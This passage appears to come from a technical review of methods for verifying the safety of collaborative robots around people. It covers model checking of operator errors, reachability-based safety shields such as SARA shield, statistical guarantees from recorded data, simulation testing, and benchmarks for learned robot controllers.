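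To keep the search manageable, the researchers allowed no more than four errors in a task of about twenty actions, which they considered reasonable for an average operator. They had no error rates to support this limit, and it may be too low for a beginner. If an operator had a one in ten chance of getting each action wrong, independently of the others, about 4% of runs would contain five or more errors. In a workcell that repeats the task 100 times a day, the proof would not cover about four runs a day.

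The search also covered only 40 time units in one workcell and 60 in the other. The researchers judged this long enough for the task to repeat several times, but the search would miss a hazard that needed a longer sequence to develop.

### When human behaviour is random

The error model describes what an operator could do, but not how likely it is. Probabilistic model checking assigns a probability to each transition and calculates the probability that a property holds. Webster and colleagues used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, in their study of a robot handing table legs to a person.

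Suppose that a sensor has some chance *q* of missing a person on each approach, and that a worker approaches the robot 50 times in a shift. If the misses are independent, the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − *q*)⁵⁰

| Chance of a miss on each approach | Chance of at least one miss in a shift |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 39.5% |

The calculation is exact in every row, but if an engineer guessed *q*, the result is only as accurate as the guess. "The probability of a miss is 4.9%" should then read "if the sensor misses one approach in a thousand, and the misses are independent, the probability is 4.9%". The independence assumption matters too, because a sensor that fails to detect a worker behind a bench will probably fail again when that worker returns to the same place.

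Statistical model checking is useful when a model is too complicated for an exact calculation. A program runs the model many times with random choices and counts how often an event occurs. About 740 runs are enough to estimate a probability to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. This margin covers only random sampling error, so more runs will not correct a false assumption about the person.

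Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, modelled a robot leading a patient along a hallway. The robot started and stopped at random, and the patient walked whenever it moved. While walking, the patient's fatigue rose with time *t* according to

*F*(*t*) = 1 − *e*^(−*λt*)

where 0 means fully rested and 1 means exhausted. While resting, it fell at a similar rate. The researchers wanted the probability that the patient would pass out while the robot was still moving. It was negligible for the first five minutes, but exceeded 90% after two hours.

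The researchers took the robot's speed from the specifications of a real machine and chose battery values to match a realistic battery life, but they assumed the fatigue rate. They set *λ* at 0.005 per second so that a patient would be exhausted after about 15 minutes of continuous walking. Fatigue in the formula is 0.99 at that point and never quite reaches 1, so the threshold for exhaustion is also a choice. A patient who tired twice as fast would reach the same level in seven and a half minutes. The 90% figure is therefore a poor forecast for any actual hospital, but it does reveal a design fault, since the robot's behaviour did not depend on how tired the patient was. Lestingi and colleagues suggest that the robot should stop for a rest when the patient falls too far behind.

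Their later work, *Analyzing the impact of human errors on interactive service robotic scenarios* (Lestingi, Manglaviti and colleagues, 2023), added human error. The designer sets the likelihood of each type of error, and the results depend on these settings. This makes the method suitable for comparing designs. If one plan for a robot's mission does better than another at every plausible error rate, the designer can prefer it without knowing the true rate. If the ranking changes within that range, someone needs to measure the true rate.

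Such measurements are scarce. In *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics*, Askarpour (2020) reviewed the available models and found that data from phones and cameras were too coarse for close work with a robot. Phones and cameras might record someone crossing a room, but not handing an object to a gripper. Vicentini and colleagues note that several earlier studies relied on fictional data about human behaviour.

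Guessed probabilities are particularly dangerous when they are used to justify leaving out protection. Askarpour describes how an engineer might save money by not guarding against a hazard if the human action that causes it has a probability far below 0.001%. That could be sensible if the figure came from a long record of similar work, but an invented figure would lead to the same decision and leave the worker unprotected. SAFER-HRC's developers avoided error probabilities partly because they lacked realistic data and partly because they wanted protection against every error that safety engineers considered relevant, however rare.

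A better test of such models is to compare their predictions with what happens when a robot and a person carry out the task. Lestingi and colleagues have built some of the tools for this. *A Deployment Framework for Formally Verified Human-Robot Interactions* (Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues, 2021) covers moving from a verified model to a working application. Lestingi's doctoral thesis (2023) describes turning the model into an executable version that can run in a real or virtual setting, so that properties verified during design also hold in operation.

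Testing the model of the person would require many trials in the real setting. If a model predicts success in 95% of missions, ten successes in ten trials are weak evidence for it, because a robot with a true success rate of 80% would also succeed in all ten about one time in nine.

### Behaviour that nobody put in the model

The main objection to all these studies is that a model checker exhaustively examines only the human behaviour included in the model, and people may behave in other ways. Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Embodied AI Reliable*, observe that human behaviour is difficult to enumerate fully at design time. *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a workcell where a robot responds to an operator's gestures. The check covers "all admissible gesture sequences", but an operator waving to a colleague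 may produce a sequence outside that set.

In one run of the 2017 SAFER-HRC model, an operator moved rapidly towards a robot that was standing still. The tool reported no hazard, because the researchers had left very unlikely scenarios out of their definitions of hazards and had treated a stationary robot in its home position as harmless. They noticed the behaviour only when they read through a simulated run. They may have been right that it was harmless, but the search could not test that judgement.

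Defenders of model checking reply that human analysts also have to imagine what people will do, and are worse at working out the consequences. An analyst may think of a repeated inspection and of a retracting arm, but never consider them together at a particular station. A model checker tries every combination the model allows. Writing the model also forces engineers to state their assumptions about the person, as *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) points out, so colleagues can challenge them.

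This reply is convincing about combinations of known behaviours, but there is less evidence that the tools outperform human analysts in practice. Vicentini and colleagues judged their search more complete than an average manual assessment, but their 60 instances include repeats of the same hazard, which a human analyst would normally list once. Askarpour, Mandrioli and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification-based Risk Assessment for Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration*, set up a direct comparison with human experts on one complex workcell. They would count the tool as validated if it found every hazard the experts had found, with comparable risk scores and similar remedies. That is a sensible minimum, but a tool could meet it without finding any hazard the experts had missed.

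The trapping hazard found in 2017 shows both the value and the limits of exhaustive search. The search revealed that a repetition error could interact with a protective measure in a way the team had not anticipated. An exhaustive search of the earlier model had missed the hazard because the analysts had not yet included repetition errors in the model.

Analysts can get better results from model checking if they look for hazards before they write the model. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) starts with a hazard analysis of a robot that helps people to dress and derives formal requirements from it. FRET is a tool that lets engineers write requirements in restricted English with a precise meaning in temporal logic. The paper notes that earlier FRET patterns for mobile robots did not explicitly include the human member of the team. Requirements that mention the person at least allow the model checker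 to test conditions involving that person.

Other researchers continue checking while the robot works. *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) presents a way to monitor the dressing task and adjust the robot's behaviour as it proceeds. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) presents a formally verified safety monitor for human-robot collaboration. A monitor can respond to an action that the designers thought unlikely if the robot's sensors detect it in time for the robot to stop.

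## Safety proofs computed while the robot moves

A model checker examines a task before the robot starts work, so it has to allow for everything a person might do over many steps. A controller can instead repeat a much shorter check while the robot moves. Sensors measure where the person is, and the check only has to cover the fraction of a second the robot needs to stop.

### Every position a person could reach

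The usual method for this check is reachability analysis, which computes every position that the person and the robot could occupy over the next moments. Suppose that a tracking system locates a hand to within 2 centimetres, and that its measurement is 0.05 seconds old. If the hand can't move faster than 1.6 metres per second, then 0.3 seconds from now it must be within

0.02 + 1.6 × (0.05 + 0.3) = 0.58 metres

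of the measured position. The robot's own positions are much easier to predict because the controller has planned them. If the two sets of positions do not overlap at any time before the robot stops, the moving robot can't touch the hand, whichever way the hand goes.

Nobody can compute the exact reachable sets for most real systems, so programs compute larger sets that are certain to contain them. The larger sets can make a robot stop unnecessarily, but they never cause it to miss a possible collision. The sets must also cover whole intervals of time, because checking only separate instants can miss a collision between them.

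Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LARC*, measured the effect of this caution on 160 simulated motions of a robot arm, with no people involved. A conventional check of 158,051 sampled positions found collisions in 21 of the motions. Their reachability method certified none of those 21, but it rejected 27 of the 139 motions that passed the conventional check. Some of the 27 may have contained a collision between samples, and the others were harmless motions the robot would have had to give up.

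### An intended motion and a way to stop

SARA shield, from the Technical University of Munich, applies reachability analysis to a robot arm that shares its workspace with people. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that sits between the motors and whatever chooses the robot's actions. The program checks each motion before the robot carries it out, so the actions can come from an unverified learned controller.

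In their experiments the program ran about 167 times a second, or once every 6 milliseconds. Each cycle has four steps:

1. Plan the intended motion for one cycle.
2. Add a failsafe trajectory, which brakes the robot to a complete stop along its planned path.
3. Check the combined motion against every position the person could reach before the robot stops.
4. If the check passes, carry out the intended motion. If it fails, follow the last failsafe trajectory that passed.

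Suppose the robot is stationary in the first cycle and its combined motion passes the check. It moves for 6 milliseconds. By then a person has reached towards it, and the next combined motion fails the check, so the robot brakes along the failsafe trajectory from the first cycle. This is safe even though the person has moved, because the first check allowed for every position the person could reach before the robot stopped.

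The same reasoning shows by induction that, at the start of every cycle, the robot has a verified way to stop. This is true in the first cycle because the robot is stationary. If it is true in one cycle, it is also true in the next, because either a new motion passes and includes its own verified stop, or the robot continues along the old stop. The program therefore never has to look further ahead than one stop.

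The induction treats a stationary robot as safe, but a stationary arm can still press a hand against a table. Thumm and colleagues focus on the initial impact, which they define as the first half second of contact. They leave sustained pressure to a separate reaction that starts once the robot detects contact.

### Which contacts the check allows

An earlier version of the program used a form of speed and separation monitoring, rejecting any motion in which a moving robot could touch a person. SARA shield adds power and force limiting, so it also accepts a motion in which contact is possible if the robot's kinetic energy at contact is low enough. The energy limit depends on the body part, the shape of the robot's tool and whether the contact could trap the person.

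The program uses the same reachable sets to detect possible trapping. If a forearm could touch both the robot and a bench during the same interval, the robot might trap the forearm against the bench. If the forearm could touch two links of the robot, the links might close on it.

This test alone would report possible trapping almost constantly when somebody works at a table, so the program rules out cases where trapping is physically impossible. A gap wider than the body part can't trap it. A link can't trap anything against a surface if every point on the link is moving away from that surface. Checking only the closest point isn't enough, because one end of a turning link can move away from a wall while the other swings towards it. Designers can also exempt pairs of links that can't close on anyone because of the robot's shape.

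A gap too wide to trap one hand might trap two hands resting on each other. When body parts could be touching, the program therefore adds their thicknesses together and applies the lowest of their limits for constrained contact.

These are some of the energy limits that Thumm and colleagues used, in joules:

| Body part | Blunt tool, trapped or free | Edged tool, body part trapped | Edged tool, body part free |
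|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.375 |
| Lower arm | 1.3 | 0.02 | 0.375 |
| Chest | 1.6 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Face | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

The limits for blunt tools come from a draft of ISO's robot standard, and most of those for edges from experiments on substitutes for human tissue. Determining whether the limits prevent injury requires laboratory measurement.

Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed. For a robot that strikes like a mass of 4.26 kilograms, the energy limit for a blunt tool and a hand allows about 0.48 metres per second. An edged tool may move at 0.42 metres per second if the hand is free, but at only 0.10 if the hand could be trapped. A program that couldn't determine whether the hand could be trapped would have to use the lower speed whenever contact was possible.

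### What the guarantee assumes

The proof in each cycle is conditional, like the design-time proofs. Thumm and colleagues state these assumptions:

- The system measures the person's pose with a bounded error and a bounded delay.
- No part of the body approaches the robot faster than 1.6 metres per second.
- The robot follows its planned motion to within a bounded error, and the program has upper limits for the speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) of every joint.
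- The program can work out the velocity and acceleration of any point on the robot to within bounded errors.
- The person does not actively move into a harmful contact, so the two never close on each other faster than the robot itself is moving.
- The program has a map that encloses every fixed object against which the robot could trap somebody.

Other conditions, stated elsewhere in the paper, are that the robot starts from rest, its links are rigid, and its designers have identified the most harmful shape on each link, including the tool. Human body parts must also be no thicker than the 95th percentile, unless someone tells the system that a larger person is working nearby.

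Several of these are domain assumptions that can fail even when the program has no faults. For example, if nobody adds the factory's bench to the map, the program will treat a person's forearm between the robot arm and the bench as free to move. It will then allow an edged tool 0.375 joules instead of 0.02, almost nineteen times the proper limit, and will repeat the error in every later cycle.

The assumed speed is also lower than ISO's 2.0 metres per second for a reaching hand. In 0.3 seconds, a hand moving at the ISO speed travels 12 centimetres further than the program allows for.

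The program assumes that only the robot's energy determines how hard a contact could be, even though it allows for a person moving at 1.6 metres per second when it works out where contact could occur. If a worker turns quickly and hits an arm arriving at 0.1 metres per second, the check may pass although most of the impact comes from the worker. Thumm and colleagues point out that most methods of power and force limiting make the same assumption, but it narrows their claim to cover arbitrary human motion.

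In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) note that such guarantees depend on accurate models, adequate sensing, motors strong enough to respond and calculations that finish in time. Computation time was not a problem for SARA shield, whose check took 0.41 milliseconds on average, with 6 milliseconds available.

### Experiments with the robot

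A robot could satisfy all the safety conditions by hardly moving, so Thumm and colleagues measured how much work their robot could still do. Six volunteers stacked blocks, solved a puzzle, drove screws and assembled parts in the workspace of a stationary robot while a motion-tracking system recorded them. The researchers then simulated how the robot would respond to the recorded movements under different safety methods. They compared the distance the robot covered along its path with the distance it would have covered at full speed.

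The robot covered 6.8% of the path under a rule that stopped it whenever anyone came within 1.17 metres of its base. It covered 59.2% under the earlier version of the program, which allowed no contact while the robot was moving. Under SARA shield, it covered 92.6% with a blunt tool and 92.5% with sharp ones.

Without contact classification, the figure for a blunt tool was 82.3%. The difference is a little puzzling, because the limits for a blunt tool are the same for both types of contact. It may come from the rule for body parts that could be touching, which applies the lowest of their limits only if trapping is possible.

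The volunteers had no moving robot to react to, so they might have behaved differently in a real shared task. The researchers partly addressed this by running the real robot while a user did the same tasks beside it. In that test, SARA shield reached 93.7% and the earlier version reached 55.9%. These results were similar to those without a moving robot, which suggests that the user's awareness of the robot had little effect on its productivity.

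To test the force of constrained contacts, the researchers drove the robot into a measuring device that imitates the stiffness of different body parts. They made five measurements for each combination of four tool shapes and five body parts, 100 in all, and none exceeded the limit. But they entered the person's position by hand so that the program would treat the device as a trapped body part. The test therefore shows that the robot slows down enough when the program has the right position and type of contact, but it doesn't test the tracking system, the prediction of human movement or the detection of trapping.

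### The pendulum test

For unconstrained contacts, Thumm and colleagues had the robot strike a stiff pendulum and measured how high it swung. If a pendulum of mass *M* rises by a height *h*, it has gained the energy

*E* = *Mgh*

where *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared. A 3.1 kilogram pendulum that gains 0.4 joules rises by only 1.3 centimetres, so the researchers used the motion-tracking system to measure the swing.

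They tested the program with five energy limits between 0.1 and 0.7 joules and six pendulum masses between 1.1 and 6.1 kilograms. They ran five collisions for each combination except the heaviest pendulum at the highest limit, which they left out to protect the robot. The pendulum's energy stayed within the limit in all 145 collisions.

At higher speeds, however, the measured energy fell far below the limit. Thumm and colleagues had assumed an elastic collision, in which no kinetic energy turns into heat or vibration, and they acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong. They argue the result is still reassuring because a person would receive less energy than the limit allows.

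That argument holds for the energy the pendulum received, but it doesn't establish how much energy the robot had. Leaving aside any further push from the motors, the pendulum can't gain more energy than the robot had, so its swing gives only a minimum for the robot's energy. The paper reverses this relationship when it says that, by conservation of energy, the robot's energy can never exceed the pendulum's.

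The elastic assumption would close this gap. In a head-on elastic collision, a robot that acts like a mass *m* passes on the share

4*mM* / (*m* + *M*)²

of its energy. The robot's effective mass was 4.26 kilograms at the point of contact, so a pendulum of 4.13 kilograms should receive almost all the energy and one of 1.13 kilograms about 66%. By testing masses close to the robot's own, the researchers could expect the pendulum's energy to match the robot's.

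If the collision is not elastic, the pendulum's energy no longer matches the robot's. If the masses are equal and the two bodies separate at half the speed at which they met, the pendulum receives about 56% of the robot's energy. A robot carrying 0.9 joules, above a limit of 0.55, would then give the pendulum 0.51 joules and pass the test.

The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that this robot transferred no more than the permitted energy to this pendulum. It casts doubt on the model of contact that the researchers used to interpret the results. It can't show whether a person would be hurt, because a rigid pendulum can't bruise or be cut. The lightest pendulum had nearly twice the effective mass of 0.6 kilograms that ISO's draft gives for a hand.

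### Fitting the model to recordings

Several of SARA shield's assumptions set bounds on the robot's errors. To find these bounds, Thumm and colleagues suggest a method called reachset conformance, in which engineers record the real robot's behavior and enlarge the uncertainty in its model until the model's reachable sets contain every recording.

Suppose a model predicts a stopping distance of 20 centimetres, but ten recorded stops range from 19.1 to 21.4. Adding an uncertainty of 1.4 centimetres either way gives a range from 18.6 to 21.4, which contains all ten. A proof that the robot is safe for every distance in that range therefore covers every recorded stop. An eleventh stop of 21.9 centimetres would fall outside the range and refute the model.

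Real models have several kinds of uncertainty, such as in the motors, sensors and starting position. A program searches for the combination whose reachable sets contain the recordings but stay small, since oversized sets would make the robot stop too often. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to work published in 2012. It also proves that models of separate parts can be joined into a valid model of the whole system, which would help an integrator who buys a robot and a sensor from different makers.

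In *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, Tang and Althoff (2024) tried the method on two small robots that struck a wooden board. They fitted a model to ten recordings of the first robot, made at 0.1 and 0.2 metres per second. The model contained all measurements from new trials at three speeds in between.

The model failed at 0.25 metres per second. The harder impact tilted the robot's mounting, which had not happened noticeably in the slower trials, so the recordings used to build the model had not captured it. After the researchers added one recording at 0.25 metres per second, the enlarged model contained the other trials at that speed and those at 0.225 metres per second.

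The second robot had a longer reach and behaved quite differently. Tang and Althoff added one recording of it to the original ten, and the new model contained most of its behaviour. At the lowest speed, some measured positions fell outside the model by less than 0.2 millimetres for about 0.05 seconds. A small extra margin would have covered this error, but an engineer could only choose that margin with confidence after seeing the error.

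### Why recordings can't cover the next person

No finite set of recordings can prove that a model contains everything the real system might do. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, say this plainly and calculate what the recordings do support. If a program adjusts *d* sizes of uncertainty to fit *n* recordings, the average probability that the model contains a new recording is at least

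1 − *d* / (*n* + 1)

With 5 adjustable sizes and 500 recordings, this probability is 99%. A stricter calculation, which allows for the chance that the recordings were unusually mild, gives at least 95%, with less than one chance in a million that the true probability is lower. Raising the 95% to 98% with the same confidence takes about 1,160 recordings in total.

These figures are useful for developing a model but low for protecting people. Even the average figure of 99% allows one motion in a hundred to fall outside the model. By the same formula, reducing this to one in a million would take about five million recordings.

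The calculation also requires the recordings and the new case to be independent samples from the same source. This is plausible for a robot arm that repeats similar movements, at least until its brakes wear or somebody changes the tool. In their brake study, Lützow and colleagues state that a design change removes the statistical guarantee until engineers have collected enough new measurements. They recommend enlarging the model in the meantime by a margin based on judgement.

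The requirement is much harder to meet for people. Five hundred recordings of six volunteers cover only six people, and if all six are healthy adults who agreed to take part in a robot experiment, the formula doesn't apply to a hurried visitor or a person with a tremor. Recording the same volunteers more would raise the calculated probability, but the sample would still leave out such people.

Recordings can still show that an assumption about people is false. SARA shield's limit of 1.6 metres per second on how fast a hand moves towards the robot comes from a standard and was not fitted to its users. One accurate recording of a faster hand would show that the limit does not hold in that workplace, while even a thousand slower recordings would only make it more credible.

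### Predicting people from camera images

The experiments with SARA shield relied on a motion-tracking system, which can require everyone near the robot to wear markers. Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, replace it with cameras and a learned model that predicts how a person will move. Instead of assuming the worst case, that a body part may move in any direction at full speed, they use smaller regions where the person will probably be.

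The researchers size these regions by conformal prediction. They run the trained model on recordings not used to train it, measure how far each prediction was from the truth, and choose a radius large enough to contain all but 1 in 10,000 of the errors. The median region was 7.6 times smaller than under the worst-case assumption, so the robot should need to stop less often.

The guarantee again requires new movements to be statistically similar to the recorded ones. The researchers calibrated the regions on recordings of one person and tested them on recordings of another. The true position of a joint fell outside its region 1.6 times in 10,000, somewhat more often than the target. A separate program checks for unfamiliar images or movements and, when it finds them, uses an earlier prediction instead, but the calibration does not cover these replacement predictions. The system also assumes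 that exactly one person is present.

From these tests and a simulation of 265 billion random placements of a person around the robot, the researchers estimated at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, with 99.999% confidence. Many shared-workspace robots need to meet a safety level that requires fewer than 10⁻⁶ per hour. The researchers call their result "necessary but not sufficient" for that level, which also requires safeguards against hardware and software faults. Their system has a single processing channel with no backup.

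In the simulation, the person was in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes of each hour. If the failure rate grew in proportion to that time, it would exceed the limit in a workplace where the person was in the path for 2.5 minutes of each hour. The estimate also doesn't apply to people who move faster than 2.0 metres per second, because the researchers removed all faster movements from the tests.

Calculation time is another difficulty. The full calculation typically took 66 milliseconds, during which a hand at 2.0 metres per second moves 13 centimetres. Predicting 0.4 seconds ahead helps offset the delay, but the researchers leave guaranteeing a maximum calculation time to future work. In trials with a real robot arm, the robot always stopped before the operator could reach it.

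Other engineers have used SARA shield's energy limits without running its full check in every cycle. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) compares a factory robot's motion with the limits for the hands, arms and torso, the parts its researchers consider most likely to be exposed. They leave out the lower body because the tool stays more than 0.9 metres above the floor. The robot's energy peaked at about 0.29 joules, 60% of the limit for a hand.

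The comparison excludes the head. In the table used by Thumm and colleagues, the limit for the face is 0.11 joules, so the same motion would have more than twice the allowed energy if a worker leaned into the robot's path, like the operator in Vicentini and colleagues' workcell.

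## Tests in simulation, for programmed and learned controllers

In a simulation, engineers can test a robot's real software instead of a model of it. The software receives signals from simulated sensors and sends commands to the motors of a simulated robot, which shares a virtual room with a simulated person. Each run covers only one situation, so engineers have to decide which situations to run and when they have run enough.

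### Coverage-driven verification

Chip designers face the same problem, because a chip's many parts work at the same time and nobody can test every combination. They use coverage-driven verification, in which software generates tests, runs them, checks the results and records what the tests have exercised. In *Coverage-Driven Verification* (2015), Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues applied the method to robots that work with people. They expected it to transfer well because a robot's software also consists of many modules running at once.

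Their example was BERT2, a robot torso with two arms that hands an object to a person. The person tells the robot to start, and it picks up the object and holds it out. When the person signals that they are ready, the robot uses its sensors to check whether they are looking at the object, have a hand near it and are holding it. It should let go only if all three readings are right. The test system has four components:

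- The test generator writes a script for the simulated person, such as "give the start signal, wait two seconds, look at the object". It then chooses exact values, such as the angle of the head.
- The driver acts out the script in the simulation and passes the resulting signals to the robot's real control code.
- The checker compares the robot's behaviour with each requirement.
- The coverage collector records which requirements, lines of code and combinations of events the tests have exercised.

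The test generator controls the simulated person and surroundings, and affects the robot's code only through them. If it fed random numbers directly into the code, many tests would contain sensor readings that no person could cause.

One requirement is that the gripper must not close when a person is too near. Whenever the code commands the gripper to close, the checker looks up the position of the person's hand in the simulation and records a failure if the centres of the gripper and the hand are within 5 centimetres of each other. If the code never sends that command during a test, the checker records the requirement as not triggered rather than passed.

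### What the handover tests found

The researchers generated tests in three ways. First, they generated random sequences of human actions, which imitate a person who ignores the procedure. Second, they generated random sequences in which the person always activated the robot first. Third, they built a formal model of the handover and used a model checker to find a path to a chosen event, such as the release of the object. They then used the person's steps along that path as a test.

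Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots*, applied all three methods to a longer list of requirements, including a speed limit of 250 millimetres per second. These are some of the results:

| Requirement | 100 random tests | 100 tests that activate the robot first | 4 tests from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the object if all three readings are right | Never triggered | Never triggered | 2 passed |
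| Do not close the gripper near the person's hand | 44 passed, 2 failed | 100 passed | 4 passed |
| Keep the robot's hand below the speed limit at all times | 100 failed | 100 failed | 4 failed |
| Keep the robot's hand below the speed limit in any collision with the person | Never triggered | Never triggered | 1 failed |

The robot broke the speed limit at the start of the handover and again when it picked up the object. The researchers suggested writing an explicit speed limit into its movements. Any test would have revealed this fault, but the collision was much harder to find. After 200 tests without a failure, the coverage record showed that none had yet produced a collision with the person. The tests therefore gave no evidence about whether the robot would strike the person too fast, though an engineer without the record might have concluded that it never did.

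The gripper closed too near a hand only in tests where the person ignored the procedure. These two failures support Araiza-Illan and colleagues' argument that random tests can create situations the engineers did not foresee. But random testing was also wasteful, since the person never activated the robot in 55 of another 100 random tests.

The researchers used that set to study combinations of what the person did and how the robot responded. They listed 33 combinations, of which 20 should be possible if the code is correct. The random tests reached only 7 of the 20. Another 340 tests derived from the model brought the total to 20, and only these tests ran the lines of code that release the object.

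Reaching all 20 means that the tests covered the researchers' list, which may omit something important. In the first study, the simulated person was just a floating head and hand, so no test could reveal that the robot would hit an elbow. More tests aren't always the right response to a gap in coverage. In two of that study's random tests, for example, the person activated the robot so late that the simulation ended before one of the checks was complete. Software can't decide whether to lengthen the simulation, change the check or dismiss the case as trivial, so an engineer has to.

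### Searching for dangerous behaviour

Coverage-driven verification tests the robot in many kinds of situation, while falsification tries to make it fail. In falsification, an engineer states a safety condition, and a search program controls the simulated worker to look for behaviour that violates the condition.

Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2020), in *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems*, adapted a method that others had used on aircraft and self-driving cars. They simulated a factory cell with fences, a laser scanner and a light curtain, whose beams detect anyone passing through. The safety condition was that nobody could touch the robot while it was moving.

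Every 0.2 seconds the simulated worker made one of 30 movements, which combined five ways of walking or turning with six positions of the upper body. A run had up to eight movements, so there were 30⁸, or about 656 billion, possible sequences. To find dangerous ones quickly, the program scored each moment as

*e*^*v* / (*d*² + 1)

where *d* is the distance between worker and robot in metres and *v* is the speed of the robot's fastest joint in metres per second. A worker 2 metres from a stationary robot scores 0.2. A worker half a metre from a robot moving at 1 metre per second scores about 2.2. The program then spent more of its runs on variations of the high-scoring sequences.

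The researchers put three flaws into the cell, one at a time, and made ten attempts to find each, with up to 200 runs per attempt. They compared two versions of the guided search with random movements.

| Flaw | Random testing | Guided search, version 1 | Guided search, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner's zone too narrow | Found in 3 of 10 attempts | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Robot too close to the light curtain | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
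| Part of a fence missing, so a worker can lean in over the scanner's zone | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The guided search was clearly better, though the test was fairly easy because the researchers knew where the flaws were and chose a starting point for each at the relevant end of the cell. They reasonably point out that an engineer would also choose sensible starting points, but an engineer looking for an unknown flaw would have less information to base that choice on.

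In *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) later simulated a worker who carried parts from a store to a robot arm, while an automated vehicle took the finished parts away. The worker's task had six steps, each one of four possible actions, which gave 4,096 possible sequences. Workflow rules, such as that the worker cannot put down a part before picking one up, reduced these to 266.

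The program first simulated sequences at a normal walking speed, starting with those closest to the correct procedure. For the riskiest sequences, it then varied the walking speed and where the worker put down the part. A sequence counted as hazardous if it could lead to a collision with more than 70% of the permitted force.

With 500 simulation runs, the guided search found an average of 34 hazardous sequences, compared with 26.7 for random testing. With 300 runs, it found 16.9 and random testing found 17.2. The guided search probably lost its advantage because it had too few runs. The program reserved 60% of them for the first stage, so with 300 runs that stage had only 180 to try 266 sequences. Another version of the search, which chose sequences at random but favoured risky ones, did worse than random testing with both 300 and 500 runs.

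Random testing also drew from the 266 sequences that satisfied the rules, so it had some benefit from them in this comparison. The rules removed about 94% of the possible sequences before any simulation began, and the study did not measure how much they contributed. They also depend on engineers being right about what a worker can't do.

### When a search finds no failure

When either method finds a failure, an engineer can replay the run, see what went wrong and check whether it could happen in the real cell. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. In the 2020 study, every cell searched had a flaw, but the guided search missed it in 3 of 60 attempts. Huck and colleagues state that their method can't guarantee safety and recommend it as an addition to other methods.

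Random testing at least makes it possible to estimate an upper limit on the accident rate. If one situation in a hundred leads to an accident, the chance that 300 independent random tests produce no accident is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 tests without an accident are fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1%. That is weak assurance for a task that a worker performs hundreds of times a day. The calculation also assumes that each situation occurs as often in the tests as in the workplace, which is far from true when a simulated worker moves at random.

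A guided search gives no such figure, because it chooses its tests deliberately. An engineer could measure what share of the hazards it finds by comparing its results with an exhaustive search of a small problem. Huck and colleagues had not done this in 2021 because of the computing time, so nobody knows how many of their 266 sequences were hazardous.

### Controllers learned from data

The robots in these studies followed programs written by people. Many newer controllers learn from recorded demonstrations instead. For example, a vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the cupboard" and produces the robot's movements.

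Such a model can attempt far more tasks than anyone could write requirements for. The requirements for BERT2 fitted on a short list because the robot had one task and one object. A household robot told to tidy the kitchen safely should put a knife in the drawer, but not while a child is reaching into it. It should clear away a half-full cup unless somebody is still drinking from it, and it shouldn't put a hot pan where a person will grab the handle. An engineer can write a rule for each of these cases, but other kitchens will contain objects, people and habits that the rules don't cover.

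The rules are also hard to connect to the controller. Zheng and colleagues observe that a goal such as "do not harm humans" is too ambiguous to formalise precisely, and that the individual pixels and signals inside a neural network have no meaning a person can interpret. A rule about knives, for example, would have to define a knife in terms of pixels.

Counting the lines of code that a test runs doesn't help much with learned controllers. A neural network performs largely the same calculations whatever the camera sees, so a single test may run almost all of the code while testing very little of what the network has learned. Some researchers have counted active neurons instead, but Zheng and colleagues report that this measure is only weakly related to finding defects. They favour measuring coverage by the objects, spatial relations, interactions and movements that appear in the tests.

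Developers sample the intended behaviour directly by giving the robot many tasks in many simulated scenes and recording what it does. This is closer to validation than to verification. But a computer scoring thousands of runs still needs written rules to decide which were safe, so each benchmark (a standard set of tasks and scores) covers only the part of safety that its developers managed to express as rules.

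### Success and safety in two benchmarks

*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides safety rules for 200 simulated household tasks. Some rules forbid the robot from dropping or toppling anything, and others set an order, such as closing a jar before lifting it. Each task has four variants, each of which changes only one thing: the wording of the instruction, the room, the positions of the objects or the colour of the main object. A monitor checks the rules at every step but does not interrupt the robot, so a run can break a rule and still complete the task, or fail the task without breaking any rule.

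Models with no training on these tasks seemed quite safe at first, breaking no rule in 78% to 83% of runs. But they completed fewer than 2% of the tasks, and in at least half of their safe runs the robot never touched a relevant object. The researchers separated the two effects with the formula

share of runs with a violation = share in which the robot touches an object × violation rate in those runs

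Before training on safe demonstrations, one model, SmolVLA, touched an object in 33% of runs and broke a rule in 51% of those, or about 17% of all runs. After training, it touched an object in 89% of runs and broke a rule in 42% of those, or 37% of all runs. Training lowered the share of rule-breaking among runs with contact, but the share among all runs more than doubled because the model touched objects much more often.

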